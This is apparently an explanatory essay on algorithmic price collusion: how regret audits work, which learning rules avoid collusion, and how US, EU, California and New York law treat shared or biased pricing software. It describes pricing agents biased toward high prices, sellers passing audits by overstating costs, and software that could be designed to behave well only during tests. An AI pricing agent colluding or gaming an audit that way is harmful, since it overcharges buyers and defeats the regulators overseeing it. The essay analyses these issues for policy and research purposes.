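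The same conclusion holds in the seven-price market, where a price of 1.6 earns more than 1.8 or 1.9 against every price the rival could charge. Once the biased agents had recovered from their unfavourable start, both charged 1.8 in 40 percent of rounds and 1.9 in 20 percent. Charging 1.6 instead would have earned a seller 0.83 more in each round at 1.8 and 1.25 more in each round at 1.9. Averaged over all rounds, the seller's regret from these choices alone was at least 0.58 per round, nearly a fifth of its profit. Random trials would account for only about 0.09 if its rival always charged the Nash price.

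The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives a formula for the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result even in the worst case. By that formula, an auditor would need about 18 billion rounds to distinguish a regret of 0.58 from one half as large in this market with 95 percent confidence. Judging by how much the estimate varies from round to round, tens of thousands might be enough in practice, but that would still take several years at one price an hour. Hartline, Wang and Zhang consider the method better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

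Hartline and colleagues' refined audit also covers sellers that never try some prices. The auditor assumes that an untried price would have brought the highest sales the data allow, which is as many as at the next lower price the seller did try, or the whole market if it tried nothing lower. A seller that always charges 1.8 would fail even if 1.8 were the competitive price, because its data can't rule out that 1.7 would have won every customer. They deliberately put the burden of proof on the seller. A firm whose language model rarely changes its price would have to try other prices at random to pass.

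### Passing the audit with a higher cost

Regulators often don't know a seller's costs, so Hartline, Long and Zhang let a seller pass if its regret is low for any cost within a plausible range. This can produce false negatives, as the 2025 paper shows with two unbiased Q-learners that have no memory and never stop experimenting. With unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, they usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium at 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost, but the same data would have implied a regret of only 0.003 if its cost had been 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the regulator knows its cost but passes if the regulator has to allow for a cost of 0.3.

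A biased seller could pass in the same way. If the unit cost in Compte's market were 1.55 instead of 1, then a price of 1.8 would be the best available reply to a rival charging 1.8, and 1.9 would be the best reply to a rival charging 1.9. A higher unit cost makes low prices less attractive because they sell more units, and a bonus for high prices has a similar effect on how prices rank. An upper bound on the cost could be enough for the regulator. If it could show that the cost was at most 1.2, the rounds with matching prices would still imply a regret of at least 0.26.

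Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating the market to narrow the range of costs, and say regulators could require outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs their customers enter. Neither step helps when a seller ignores information that would have led it to charge less, which is the other gap conceded in the 2024 paper.

### Which learning rules rule out high prices

A regulator could try to approve learning rules in advance instead of auditing their results. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) identifies a large class of rules that lead to competitive prices in a duopoly with the same kind of demand that Calvano and colleagues used. An agent in this class learns to almost never take an action that has done worse than some particular alternative in nearly every past round. If both sellers use such agents, their prices almost always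 end up within two grid steps of the Nash price. The class includes every method with vanishing calibrated regret, as well as common methods such as multiplicative weights, which shifts probability toward actions with higher past payoffs. Vanishing external regret alone doesn't guarantee competitive prices, because Nisan and Zerah prove that two sellers with that property can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a market where buyers must buy from one of them.

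Compte's biased agents are clearly outside the class, since they usually charge 1.8 or 1.9 even though 1.6 would have earned more in every round. Nisan and Zerah attribute collusion among Calvano and colleagues' agents to foresight, because a Q-learner with memory can learn that a price cut leads to a period of low profits. Compte's agents have no memory, so foresight can't explain their high prices.

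A bias can also undo the guarantee for an approved rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that sees what both actions would have earned in each round and picks the one with the higher average would always defect. If its owner adds a fixed bonus of 0.6 to the average for cooperating, it will cooperate forever with a rival that cooperates, because defecting against that rival earns only 0.5 more. A regulator that approves a learning rule would also need to check how each firm has configured it, whereas a data audit picks up the effect of the configuration automatically.

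Looking for punishment after a price cut would work much worse. Suppose two biased agents are charging 1.8 and an auditor forces one of them down to 1.6 for a round. The other's profit falls from 3.48 to 1.73, but at a learning rate of 0.1 this lowers its Q-value for 1.8 by only about 0.009. Unless another price had nearly as high a Q-value, it will charge 1.8 again in the next round. The auditor would see no retaliation and might clear a pair that earns far more than the competitive profit. The test can also find punishment where there is none, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same apparent punishment after a price rise.

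### Why courts look for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A firm that raises its price alone doesn't violate it, even if it expects its rivals to follow. Hartline and colleagues cite a 1993 Supreme Court decision that describes tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In a market with few sellers, courts find it hard to distinguish tacit collusion from independent decisions that take rivals into account, and they lack a workable remedy. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked in 1988 how anyone could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets prices. Plaintiffs therefore need evidence of an agreement, or of parallel pricing plus something that makes independent action unlikely.

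European Union law is somewhat broader, because Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements. A concerted practice can exist without a binding promise, but it still requires some contact through which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. In its 1993 Wood Pulp judgment, it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. An equilibrium bias is a plausible alternative explanation, since each firm profits from it without any contact.

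According to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), one of the main challenges in regulating algorithmic collusion is that the algorithms communicate only implicitly, while legal doctrine depends on overt communication. Compte's agents are an extreme case because they ignore each other's prices, which leaves hardly anything a court could treat as communication.

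### Three sources of the same bias

If each firm sets its own bias, neither US nor EU law seems to reach the conduct. A firm could try several biases, find that 0.04 earns the most and keep it. Its rival could do the same a year later. Emails revealing the bias and its purpose would show that the firm expected to profit from higher prices, but not that it had agreed anything with its rival. A message from one firm to the other about which bias to use would be evidence of an agreement.

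A vendor that supplies the same bias to competing firms does have an agreement with each of them, but the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) shows why that may not be enough. Hotel guests sued several Las Vegas Strip operators that had begun licensing the same pricing software at different times between 2004 and about 2014. The software recommended room prices at least once a day, and the vendor advertised that hotels accepted 90 percent of its recommendations. The hotels didn't have to follow the recommendations, and the guests didn't allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to price another's rooms.

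The guests had also claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, but dropped that claim on appeal. The judges wrote that such an agreement would undoubtedly be illegal. They accepted that each software licence was also an agreement, but found that none of the licences limited how the hotels competed for guests. Higher prices after the hotels adopted the software were therefore not enough for a case. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* describes the ruling as the first appellate decision on algorithmic pricing software. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

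By this reasoning, a vendor could sell the same biased agent to every seller in a market, as long as each bought it independently and remained free to override it. The case against the vendor would be stronger if customers couldn't switch the bias off, as with one of RealPage's features, because the licence itself would then restrict their pricing. Customers' knowledge could also matter. In the EU's Eturas case of 2016, a travel booking system messaged the agencies using it to announce a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. A vendor and its customers would run a similar risk if the vendor told them all about a shared bias. Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) notes that the Justice Department takes a stricter view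 than the Ninth Circuit and that other circuits could also disagree with it.

A bias that a model developer trains in is the hardest for auditors and courts to reach. The developer may never have meant the model to set prices, and the firms using it may not know that it favors high prices. Each firm has a contract with the developer, but an ordinary contract for model access doesn't specify what the firm must charge. If the firms don't know about the bias, it is hard to see what they could have agreed to. Even if competing firms chose a model because its developer advertised that it avoided price wars, plaintiffs would still have to show that the firms hadn't each chosen it independently.

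### California's and New York's laws

California has amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to deal with pricing algorithms in every industry. The California Legislature's *AB 325* makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. Ziser Smith's *AB 325 and SB 763* explains that the term covers software or other technology used by two or more people. The statute limits it to technology that draws on competitors' data. Another clause, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, bans using or distributing such an algorithm while coercing someone to adopt its recommended price. According to Pillsbury, the governor signed the law on October 6, 2025, with an effective date of January 1, 2026.

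A firm that writes its own agent and sets its own bias is not using a common algorithm. A vendor's biased software might count as one, and so might a language model if several firms feed it their rivals' prices. But a violation would still require a conspiracy or coercion, so Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* doubts that the law bans much that was previously legal.

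An earlier version of AB 325 would have banned distributing a common algorithm to two or more people with the intent that they use it to price similar products, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. That could have covered a vendor's bias without proof that its customers had conspired. The final bill was narrower. *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), from Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry's office, says that Senate amendments clarified when businesses are liable and how the bill defines the algorithms.

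The change that matters most for hidden biases may be the lower standard for complaints under the Cartwright Act. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a complaint now only has to make a conspiracy plausible, without alleging facts that tend to exclude independent action. More cases may therefore last long enough for plaintiffs to demand the software's code and settings. In a program like Compte's, the bias is a single number in the rule for choosing a price, so it would no longer be hard to detect once plaintiffs had them. They would still have to prove the conspiracy at trial.

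New York's law, bill A1417B, applies only to residential rents. It covers software that collects and processes data from two or more landlords and recommends rents, as well as landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on those recommendations. A product falls under the law because it pools data, whether or not it favours high rents. The law would not cover a landlord that used only its own records and refused to cut rents.

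### Prohibiting algorithms without an agreement

Harrington proposed in 2018 that competition law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms, even without an agreement between firms. According to Hartline and colleagues, he argued that regulators can examine an algorithm in a way that they can't examine a manager's mind. They could read its code, or feed it made-up market data and watch how it sets prices. Hartline and colleagues object that reading a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, and that a firm could design its software to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

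Deciding what to prohibit is just as difficult. A ban on algorithms that punish price cuts would not cover a biased agent without memory. Banning any bonus for high prices would cover Compte's agents, but a firm could get a similar result by telling an unbiased agent that its unit cost was 1.55 instead of 1. A broad ban would also penalise firms that have ordinary reasons to resist low prices, such as protecting a brand or avoiding frequent price changes.

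Regret audits don't require a list of forbidden features. Hartline argues that they also give firms a clear way to comply, because algorithms with vanishing regret already exist and any seller can adopt one regardless of what its rivals do. This partly answers Breyer's question. A court couldn't easily supervise a manager who had been told to ignore rivals' reactions, but a regulator could check whether a program's prices were close to the best reply to its rivals' actual prices.

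The answer works only if the law should forbid firms to consider how rivals will react to their prices. A seller with an equilibrium bias could truthfully say that a lower price would have earned it less in the long run, because its rival would have cut its price too. This defence fails under the audit, which holds the rival's prices fixed. Hartline and colleagues hold them fixed on purpose. They discuss algorithms that measure regret after rivals have reacted, and regard the additional outcomes these allow as collusion. Critics of a ban could reply that anticipating competitors' reactions is a normal part of running a business, and that an independent shopkeeper who did the same by hand would break no law.

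Error rates should matter a lot in this dispute. An audit that allows a wide range of costs will pass many biased sellers, while a narrow range may fail honest sellers whose costs the regulator has underestimated. Hartline and colleagues treat the audit as a per se rule, meaning that failing it would be illegal without further proof of harm, but they would have regulators examine costs case by case when the plausible range is wide. That makes the rule fairer to independent sellers, but slower and more expensive to enforce. Other proposals face the same trade-off. San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting, for example, also excludes software that would increase competition. Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner would instead require firms to attach a monitoring program that adjusts their algorithm's prices to keep regret low. Such a program could offset a bias without anyone having to find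 it, but it would also need good cost data.
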